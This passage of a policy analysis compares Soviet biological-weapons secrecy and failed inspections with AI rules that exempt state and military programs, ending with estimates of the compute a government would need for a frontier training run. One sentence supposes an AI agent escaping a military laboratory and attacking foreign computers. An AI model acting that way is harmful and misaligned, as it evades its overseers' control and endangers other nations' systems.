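Ken Alibek followed in the autumn of 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and before that had run one of its largest production plants, so he knew much more than Pasechnik about manufacturing and the organisation as a whole. Wampler and Blanton conclude from his account that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the program. But defectors can be wrong too, and Leitenberg disputes Alibek's later story of a germ warhead for the SS-18, a Soviet intercontinental missile. He says Soviet engineers never completed one and that Alibek didn't mention the warhead when American officials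 debriefed him.

By the time Alibek arrived, Yeltsin, now president of Russia, had already admitted that the program existed. His admission came thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, even though the first official suspicions had been largely correct.

### What Soviet officials were told

Soviet fears of American germ weapons were well founded until November 1969, when President Nixon ended the American program. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst whom Zilinskas quotes, describes a top secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match American work on chemical and germ weapons. Garthoff never obtained the text, but he found a reference to it in the index of the party's closed files.

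Nixon's decision should have eased those fears. The United States destroyed its weapons in front of journalists, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former weapons laboratories that were being converted into a cancer research centre. Their leader, Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the laboratories much as the army had left them. Even a thorough tour would have shown only that weapons work had stopped at that site.

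According to Zilinskas, the Soviet account was that the Americans had closed their government laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and companies. This was close to what the Soviet Union was doing with Biopreparat. The account was very hard to disprove because the United States had thousands of laboratories and couldn't open them all.

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed remembered compulsory KGB briefings about American germ weapons work. They were told that the "US is doing it," so the Soviet Union had to do it too. Biopreparat's scientists recalled that the officers never offered evidence, and some thought the sessions were a crude appeal to patriotism. The briefings show what the KGB wanted scientists to believe, which isn't necessarily what its leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the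 American program was over but may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money from the Politburo.

Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans had really given up germ weapons and still supported the Soviet program. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides list another possible motive, that the Soviet Union saw a chance to get ahead because the United States had stopped. Better information about the United States would have reassured a general who wanted germ weapons because he thought the Americans were cheating, but it would not have addressed the motive of one who believed they had stopped and might have wanted the advantage.

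### The American deception

American intelligence agencies made the false story easier to believe. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and germ weapons research. One of them was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who secretly worked for the Americans. At first the agencies wanted to mislead Soviet scientists about which germs the United States was working on. After Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up its offensive germ weapons program, the double agents' messages also claimed that it was secretly keeping one.

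Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the National Security Council and the CIA didn't learn of the operation until 1971, and that it ended by the middle of that year. According to his slides, the FBI had described it to a State Department group, and someone there saw the danger and alerted the council. Leitenberg doesn't know whether the double agents then sent a correction or stopped communicating.

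The false messages went out between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Soviet leaders were deciding whether to build a much larger germ weapons program. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever." In 2012 the Bangor Daily News reported that, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's new book, Soviet officials had increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. But the passage it quoted said only that the deception "may have led" to a massive expansion of anthrax work. FAS's summary of the book calls the operation a horrendous mistake but makes a weaker claim about its effect, that it may have reinforced something Soviet officials already believed.

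Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had found no mention of it in the available papers of the Politburo and Central Committee. He had also interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists, and according to his slides, none of his informants had heard of it. The deception also does not appear in any account of the 1971 memorandum in which Ovchinnikov asked for the program.

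The party papers are weaker evidence than they first seem, because they cover only 1986 to 1992. Officials managing the program fifteen years after its approval had little reason to discuss old spy reports. The papers suggest that by then nobody was using the double agents' story to defend the program, although its supporters still claimed in general terms that the Americans were cheating.

The interviews have a similar weakness. Zilinskas points out that Biopreparat's scientists, and even its managers, had no access to top-level decisions. A double agent's report would have gone to a handful of intelligence officers and generals, and none of the officers who ran the program has spoken honestly about it. Leitenberg's Politburo and Foreign Ministry witnesses were closer to power, but they might not have seen the raw reports either.

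The accounts of the 1971 memorandum are second-hand, but they are more directly relevant to the decision. Ovchinnikov could make his case without Polyakov's reports.

The main evidence that the deception mattered is its timing, which shows only that it could have. Leitenberg is probably right that the Soviet Union would have built the program anyway, but the false reports may still have persuaded some planners to make more anthrax. KGB and General Staff files from 1970 and 1971 might settle that question, but Russia keeps them closed.

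According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence had two decades to look for a site where the imaginary American program could have been operating, but never found one. The KGB nevertheless kept telling scientists that the program existed.

### The toxins the CIA kept

A small part of the CIA did disobey Nixon. In February 1970 he extended his ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce, and ordered the government to destroy its stocks. CIA employees kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom. The poison was still in CIA storage when the BWC took effect in March 1975. The public learned of it that September, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church questioned the agency's director, William Colby.

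The amount was enough to kill a great many people one at a time but useless for attacking an army, so this wasn't a secret weapons program in any military sense. It also doesn't fit the idea of a covert breach by a government, since the president's own intelligence agency had failed to carry out his order, and nobody outside the agency had checked whether it did.

A Soviet analyst who read about the hearings would have had fair reason to doubt American assurances. The hearings were much better evidence than anything Polyakov supplied, because the information was true and the Americans had admitted it in public. They came four years after the Soviet decision, so they can't have caused it. But they show that even when a head of government makes a sincere promise, some secret agencies under him may not carry it out. A limit on AI that depended on presidential orders alone would have the same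 weakness.

### Protests and denials

The Politburo was discussing how to hide or reduce the germ weapons program three years before Pasechnik defected. Talks on a separate treaty banning chemical weapons had raised the prospect of foreigners inspecting Soviet sites, and in November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons. But the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat kept getting extensions, and the plan left advanced research untouched. The threat of inspection made Soviet leaders less willing to store finished weapons, but they still wanted to be able to make them.

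After Pasechnik's defection, Soviet officials expected questions and argued over how to answer them. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept papers from the argument, which Hoffman later published. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict Moscow's years of denials that it had ever had germ weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording.

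On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow privately delivered a joint protest, hoping to settle the matter without embarrassing Gorbachev. (Leitenberg's testimony gives the date as March, but May fits the Kremlin papers.) The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, admitted in a letter to Gorbachev that by 1985 the military had developed twelve germ weapon "recipes" and the means to use them. But his account of the program was selective and partly false, and Leitenberg notes that he repeated the claim that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners.

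Two days later, while sharing a limousine on a sightseeing trip, US Secretary of State James Baker handed Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper setting out what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In August he gave Baker an answer that officials had prepared in Zaikov's office: "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze hinted in his memoirs that he was ashamed of this answer.

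Others in Moscow knew that what they were being asked to say was false. Before he defected, Alibek took Biopreparat's draft reply to the Foreign Ministry, where Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that none of the draft was true.

British and American leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet germ weapons program with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev first promised to find out, then denied that the program existed and said he had heard that the Americans had one. Leitenberg says the documents prove beyond doubt that Gorbachev knew. Hoffman is more cautious about the years before Zaikov's letter, but Gorbachev certainly knew a good deal after it.

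Leitenberg argues that Gorbachev was too weak to confront the military. He was losing Eastern Europe and facing food shortages, and by late 1990 he depended on hardliners in the army and the KGB. Western leaders did not want to weaken him further. Their discretion may have been sensible, since they also needed his cooperation on Germany and nuclear weapons, but it let him keep denying the program with few consequences.

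Americans and Britons first visited Soviet germ weapons sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they came.

### Reciprocal visits

Yeltsin told Bush privately in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, including the one about Sverdlovsk. He repeated this publicly that spring, and in April he issued a decree committing Russia to the BWC. But he broke his promise to dismiss the generals who had run the program, some of whom had advised him to continue it. He complained that officials were stonewalling the deputies he sent to find out what was happening.

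Another defection from Pasechnik's old institute led Britain and the United States to press Russia again. In September 1992 the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation and promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites.

The civilian side opened up. American and European aid programs paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities, and the foreigners who came with the money became satisfied that these were now doing legitimate research and business. The Defence Ministry's three main institutes stayed closed. They probably needed foreign money less, and they were run by the same officials who had been hiding the program. Leitenberg says that when Russian diplomats agreed to something in the negotiations, the military and the arms industry reversed it.

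The terms of the agreement helped them. At the first meeting in London in 1990, Soviet negotiators had persuaded the State Department that visits should be reciprocal, so that Soviet experts could inspect American and British sites in return. The British had opposed this. Davis argues that reciprocity was a mistake, because only one side had a program to inspect. Russian officials asked to see American military and commercial sites that they knew Washington would refuse to open, and could then claim that the Americans were the ones with something to hide.

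They also insisted that everyone agree on detailed rules and definitions before anyone entered a Defence Ministry site. They said the lack of such rules had led the visitors to make false accusations. They also demanded access to the US Army and Navy's overseas medical research laboratories. The talks made no progress from late 1993 and ended in 1996.

Davis and Leitenberg both tell this story from the Western side. After years of KGB briefings, a Russian officer might sincerely have wanted to inspect an American drug company, but the demand would have blocked the talks whether or not he was sincere. Reciprocity worked under New START because both sides had weapons to declare. The United States had no germ weapons, so Russian negotiators could always ask about another building, no matter how many the Americans opened.

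Russia's three military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Davis testified to Congress in 2014. Davis thought Russia had never fully given up its germ weapons. Leitenberg said there was no way to know. He and Zilinskas had written in their book that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared."

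## Which AI rules and proposals exempt military and intelligence work?

Most existing AI rules do not cover a state's own military and intelligence work, either because they expressly exempt it or because they place duties only on companies. A government that suspected another state of running a secret AI program could not accuse it of breaking those rules. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention still applied to the three military institutes that Russia kept closed to outsiders, so Western governments could accuse Moscow of violating it.

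The laws below require developers to test, document and report on their systems, or restrict how people may use them. None of them stops anyone from training a more powerful model, so there is not yet a cap that binds companies and exempts state programs. The exemptions matter because legislators who write a cap may copy the scope of existing laws.

### Europe leaves defence to somebody else

The European Union's AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies. It can impose duties on a welfare office that uses AI to assess claims, but not on a defence ministry that uses AI to choose targets. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including a private contractor hired by the ministry.

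The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. The Act still covers a system sold to both hospitals and armies, so a company can't exempt an ordinary product by finding a military customer for it. It also covers a military system once somebody puts it to civilian use.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them, with extra duties for models whose training used more than 10^25 operations. Those rules apply to developers who put a model on the European market, so a defence ministry that trained a model for itself and never sold it would probably fall outside them even without a military exemption.

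The EU could not simply have deleted the AI Act's national security exemption, because its founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* of the act cites this as one reason for the exemption and describes public international law as the proper place for rules on military AI.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty that binds governments, but it excludes national defence entirely. It also lets a government exempt work that protects national security, as long as that work respects international law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU's legislators left defence to international law, but this treaty doesn't cover it either. The laws of war restrict how European armies use AI in combat, but not which AI systems they may train.

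Lawyers still disagree about how far the EU exemption extends. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a future court ruling could narrow it, and national security is hard to separate in practice from public security. That uncertainty matters mostly for policing and surveillance. A large training run inside a defence ministry would be much more clearly exempt.

### California can't regulate the Pentagon

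California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. The largest companies must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law covers only individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental bodies, so it doesn't apply to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. California couldn't have included them, because the US Constitution prevents states from directly regulating the federal government.

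SB 53 covers some work that the public never sees, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency could therefore exempt a developer from reporting part of its work by forbidding the disclosure in their contract.

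New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly imposes duties on large private developers and sets no limit on what they may build.

Only Congress or the president could impose a limit on American state programs, and some members of Congress want one in some form. After the November summit between Trump and Xi, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She described the priority as reining in "frontier AI labs", and a bill that followed that wording closely would bind only commercial labs.

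### Chinese rules cover what the public sees

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Chinese army doesn't need a special exemption, because it has no reason to offer its models to the public. A Chinese company could also train a model for the army without coming under these rules.

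The Chinese measures don't cover models inside military facilities because regulators mainly wanted to control what chatbots tell the public, and the public doesn't use those models.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the country's armed forces. The law doesn't limit AI, but it shows how China has divided authority between civilian regulators and the military. If a future Chinese law capped training runs and left military matters to the commission in the same way, the commission would decide whether any cap applied to the military, and it might not publish its decision.

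Xi Jinping heads both the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, so he could order the same limit for companies and the army, whereas California's legislature cannot set limits for the US military.

### The NSA decides which models count

President Trump issued two directives on AI in June 2026. The first, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, orders officials to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

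Developers can volunteer their models for assessment. If a model qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

The scheme is designed for private developers that are about to release a model. An intelligence agency that builds a model for its own use has no release date and no reason to submit the model to anyone. Nobody outside the government gets to see the NSA's models. The NSA would probably also use the company models it judges, and it may see the strongest cyber models before most of the companies' customers do.

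The leading companies agreed in August to a framework based on the order, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. According to Nolan's source, it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be left out.

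Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on 9 September to publish the White House's AI framework. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether it covers a model that a company builds under a classified contract. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency rather than the NSA to review models, because Congress and the public could question it more easily. But a civilian agency might struggle to get access to classified projects, so the change wouldn't by itself bring state programs under review.

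### American agencies have limits on use

The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does bind the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its main purpose is to get them to adopt AI faster. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the directive 5 June, though some accounts give 6 June.

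The memorandum bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and from building ideological bias into it. Commanders remain responsible for how their people use AI. The defence secretary had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which governs how much human judgement the use of force requires.

None of this limits how capable a model may become. The memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products don't suit their security needs or missions. It also orders a plan for new high-security computing facilities that can run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The Pentagon could train the world's most powerful model without breaching the published text, provided it used the model lawfully.

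The memorandum comes close to limiting development by requiring agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct them. If a model became so capable that nobody could reliably do this, agencies couldn't adopt it under the rule. But agencies would be judging their own systems, and because the rule governs what they adopt, it wouldn't clearly stop them from training a model that capable to find out whether they could control it.

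The memorandum also has a classified annex, which was due in early September. The annex might set a ceiling on capability, but a secret ceiling couldn't reassure Chinese officials, because they wouldn't know it existed.

American commentators have read the directives in opposite ways. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution after the administration's earlier hands-off policy, and points to the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC thinks the protections are weak and, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. They disagree mostly about how well the government has limited its use of AI, and even if Klare is right, the memorandum leaves agencies free to build stronger models.

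In February, Anthropic tried to limit the state by contract, asking the Pentagon not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. The June memorandum now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it without the government's approval. An AI company that joined a pause could still stop training new models, but it couldn't switch off the ones the military was already using. This is already a practical question, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum mentions agreements in May with eight AI companies for work on classified networks.

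### What the companies promised

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

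Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. **Technical controls** inside the company, to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. **An internal team** that tests whether those controls work.
3. **An outside auditor** or evaluator who tests them independently.
4. **A committee of the company's board** that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

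Trump signed the accord too, but all these duties fall on the companies. A company keeps its promise by monitoring its models as they become more powerful, and it never has to stop developing them.

The accord arguably covers a model that one of the six companies trains for the Pentagon, because each company promised to monitor "its models" and nothing in the quoted wording exempts military customers. But an auditor without a security clearance couldn't examine a classified model. The accord doesn't cover models that government staff train themselves.

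The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress codified the steps without changing who they apply to, American law would require audits of companies but not of the NSA.

Two other appeals that September went further than the accord, because they were meant to slow AI development itself. In their letter on pacing the frontier, the employees asked governments to act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

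Companies can take the first two of Amodei's steps, but those steps wouldn't affect a state program. Global cooperation could, if governments agreed to slow their own projects as well as their companies'. A government could also do everything the employees' letter asks by regulating every private laboratory in the country, while continuing its own work. Anyone who wants state programs included would have to ask for that separately.

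### Proposals with no military exception

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked "all AI labs" to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *Time* magazine that this was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote, "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries."

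People who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about military exemptions because they fear different things. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If he is right, exempting the military from a ban would defeat its purpose. Someone who mainly worries about criminals using AI to hack hospitals could reasonably accept an exemption, because armies already have dangerous tools and rules for handling them. An American official who mainly fears the Chinese army would want limits to cover that army, but might still want an exemption for the Pentagon.

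The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all UN member states that would allow general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their developers could guarantee their safety. One of its thresholds is 10^25 operations. The proposal does not mention military programs. It would ban a kind of training run regardless of who carries it out, so it seems to cover defence ministries, but a government that wanted an exemption could exploit the omission during negotiations.

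MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Each government would promise "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds", and separately to stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. A secret run above the limit in a military data centre would therefore put the state itself in breach of the treaty.

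The threshold is very low by current standards. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, running at the same speed, would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds

MIRI's draft would also limit post-training runs, which a cap on initial training runs would miss, to 10^23 operations. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training. Governments would also promise not to do research that the treaty bans, including some work on better training methods.

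The draft would let the 15-member council of a new international agency make exceptions for larger training runs with particular purposes, by a two-thirds majority. Its examples are safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, but the wording is loose enough that a government could request an exception for a military use. The United States and China would have one vote each on the council, so neither could exempt itself.

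Under a treaty like this, an intelligence agency would have to give the international agency its training code and supervised access to the data before starting a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. If the data consisted of intercepted messages, showing them to foreign officials could reveal whose communications the intelligence agency was reading. MIRI's proposal would require inspectors to protect secrets, but many intelligence officials would presumably refuse to rely on that.

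Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed anything like the MIRI draft. The draft is useful here mainly as proof that a single sentence can make a limit cover the state, though persuading governments to accept that sentence is harder than writing it.

### What the American and Chinese presidents agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike most AI rules, their statement covered the two governments themselves. But it restricted only one use of AI and left both governments free to train any AI system they wanted.

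The Biden administration had adopted a similar rule at home. Guidance issued under its 2024 memorandum on national security AI forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text doesn't replace the nuclear rule. The classified annex or another policy may contain a replacement, so US policy may not have changed. Still, the rescission shows how easily a president can remove a limit that rests on an earlier president's orders.

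The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 covers the "risks and benefits" of AI and sets no limit on either side. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new communication channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release.

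Testing models before release would make commercial products safer in both countries, but it wouldn't cover a military model that nobody intended to release. The incident channel could be more useful for military models. If an AI agent escaped from a military laboratory and attacked foreign computers, a quick warning might stop the other side from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack. But neither government has publicly promised to report accidents in its military programs.

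Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two slightly different ways. In News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. In a Reuters report of the same interview, carried by The Straits Times, he also says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

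The second version requires much less. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, a human was involved in launching the operation, but the drones' later choices might break the first version, which covers any decision. Neither version defines "involved." An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds, with no time to check it, has arguably been involved in the decision.

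Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin did issue a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The published accounts of the AI understanding rest on Bessent's interview, so nobody outside the two governments can check which of his versions is closer to what the presidents said. Without published wording, it would also be hard to accuse either side of breaking the agreement.

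Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump's position was less clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

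### Who would have to obey

In the table, "development" means a limit on how capable a model may become or how large a training run may be, and "use" means a limit on what people do with AI.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Are state programs exempt? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | Yes, if the work is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Use, with testing and documentation duties |
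| Council of Europe AI convention | Governments that join | Yes for defence; governments may also leave out national security | Use, to protect human rights |
| California's SB 53 | Private developers | Yes, and federal contracts prevail where they conflict | Neither; it requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large private developers | Yes | Neither; it requires disclosure |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Yes, if they offer nothing to the public | Use |
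| China's Data Security Law | Organisations that handle data | The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military data | Neither; it protects data |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | Yes in practice, because agencies don't release their models | Neither; it offers review before release |
| NSPM-11 | US military and intelligence agencies | No, but the annex is secret | Use |
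| White House Accord | Six companies | Yes | Neither; it promises controls and audits |
| Employees' letter of 2026 | Asks governments to act | Depends on what governments do | Development |
| Amodei's essay | AI companies, then governments | Depends on what governments agree | Development |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal | Everyone | No | Development |
| PauseAI's proposed treaty | All UN member states | None mentioned | Development and release |
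| MIRI's draft treaty | Governments and everyone in their jurisdiction | No, unless the council votes for an exception | Development |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Both governments | No | Use, for nuclear weapons only |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | Unclear whether it covers military incidents | Neither; it provides for talks and warnings |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Both governments, by Bessent's account | No | Use, in military decisions |

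## Could a government build frontier AI without the commercial labs?

An exemption for state programs matters only if governments can use it. The American government could probably train a frontier model within a few years if it bought, rented or took over enough chips. The Chinese government would find this harder, because China has far fewer good chips. There is no public evidence that either is trying. Both countries' armed forces use models that companies trained, and training those models further would be much cheaper than starting from scratch.

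### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when it began operating. Over that period, companies' share of the total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed ownership accounts for the rest.

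In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at a US government laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 chips. The largest known publicly owned machine was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus' performance.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think they may have understated the shift to private ownership, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. But that is true only of machines that governments announce, and a secret military supercomputer wouldn't be in the data.

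Newer figures track chips instead of whole machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns roughly a quarter, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. These shares imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies own about one million. Epoch doesn't list governments separately, so its figures don't show whether the public share has changed.

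The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could supply the millions China would need to catch up. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, measured by the chips' rated speed, which they may not reach in practice.

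A defence ministry could train AI on rented chips instead of buying its own. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies.

### Power, people, data and weights

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main limit on larger machines, because the leading machine's power needs have doubled every year. American companies have to find this power themselves, though the federal government can offer land and faster permits. State-owned companies run China's grid, so Beijing could more easily direct power to a site it chose.

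Most of the people who know how to train frontier models work for companies. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that universities' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. The American and Chinese governments both employ scientists who run very large computers, for example at American national laboratories and Chinese military universities. Some of these scientists' skills would carry over, but the governments would still need people who had trained a frontier model.

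Data is less of an obstacle. Much of the text that developers use for pre-training comes from the public internet, which governments can copy as easily as companies can. Companies also have their customers' conversations and material that they pay experts to write. Intelligence agencies have intercepted messages and satellite images that no company can get. Training on these could make a model much better at military work without making it better at everything else.

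The United States and China differ most in how easily a government can get their labs' existing weights. The leading American labs mostly keep theirs private, so an American agency needs a company's cooperation to use them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that most Chinese labs publish their weights and have stayed close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute. Both the Chinese army and the Pentagon can download those models without asking anyone.

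### What a frontier training run would take

Outside researchers estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its Grok 4 model. Suppose a government wanted to do the same in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) with chips like those in the cluster described earlier, which each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% of their rated speed:

chips = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

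Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

power = 145,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 200 megawatts

This is about as much electricity as 165,000 American households use. The 40% is the average that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs. They estimate 300 megawatts for the 200,000 chips in Colossus, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip. Using that figure would raise the total slightly.

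They also estimate that Colossus' hardware cost $7 billion. At the same price per chip, 145,000 chips would cost about $5 billion, not including the building. The most expensive government machines in their data, El Capitan and Frontier, cost about $600 million each. Either government could afford $5 billion, but it would be a much larger purchase than those machines.

Existing machines would take very different amounts of time to finish the run. The figures below assume that each machine runs nothing else and achieves 40% of its rated speed, which is optimistic for machines built for other kinds of science.

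| Machine | Owner | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, as of March 2025 | xAI | 72 days |
| Solstice, planned, with 100,000 chips | US Department of Energy and company partners | 145 days at most |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | 11 months |
| Sunway OceanLight, from 2021 | Chinese state | More than six years |

The estimate for Solstice assumes that its chips are no faster than those in the example. They should be considerably faster, because the department has chosen a newer generation. If the department builds Solstice as planned, the US government will have a machine that could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a few months.

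But developers need compute for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' largest machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. The frontier has also moved since Grok 4. There is no public estimate of the compute used for the newest frontier models, so a government that planned for 145,000 chips might only match the frontier of 2025.

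### What the US government is doing

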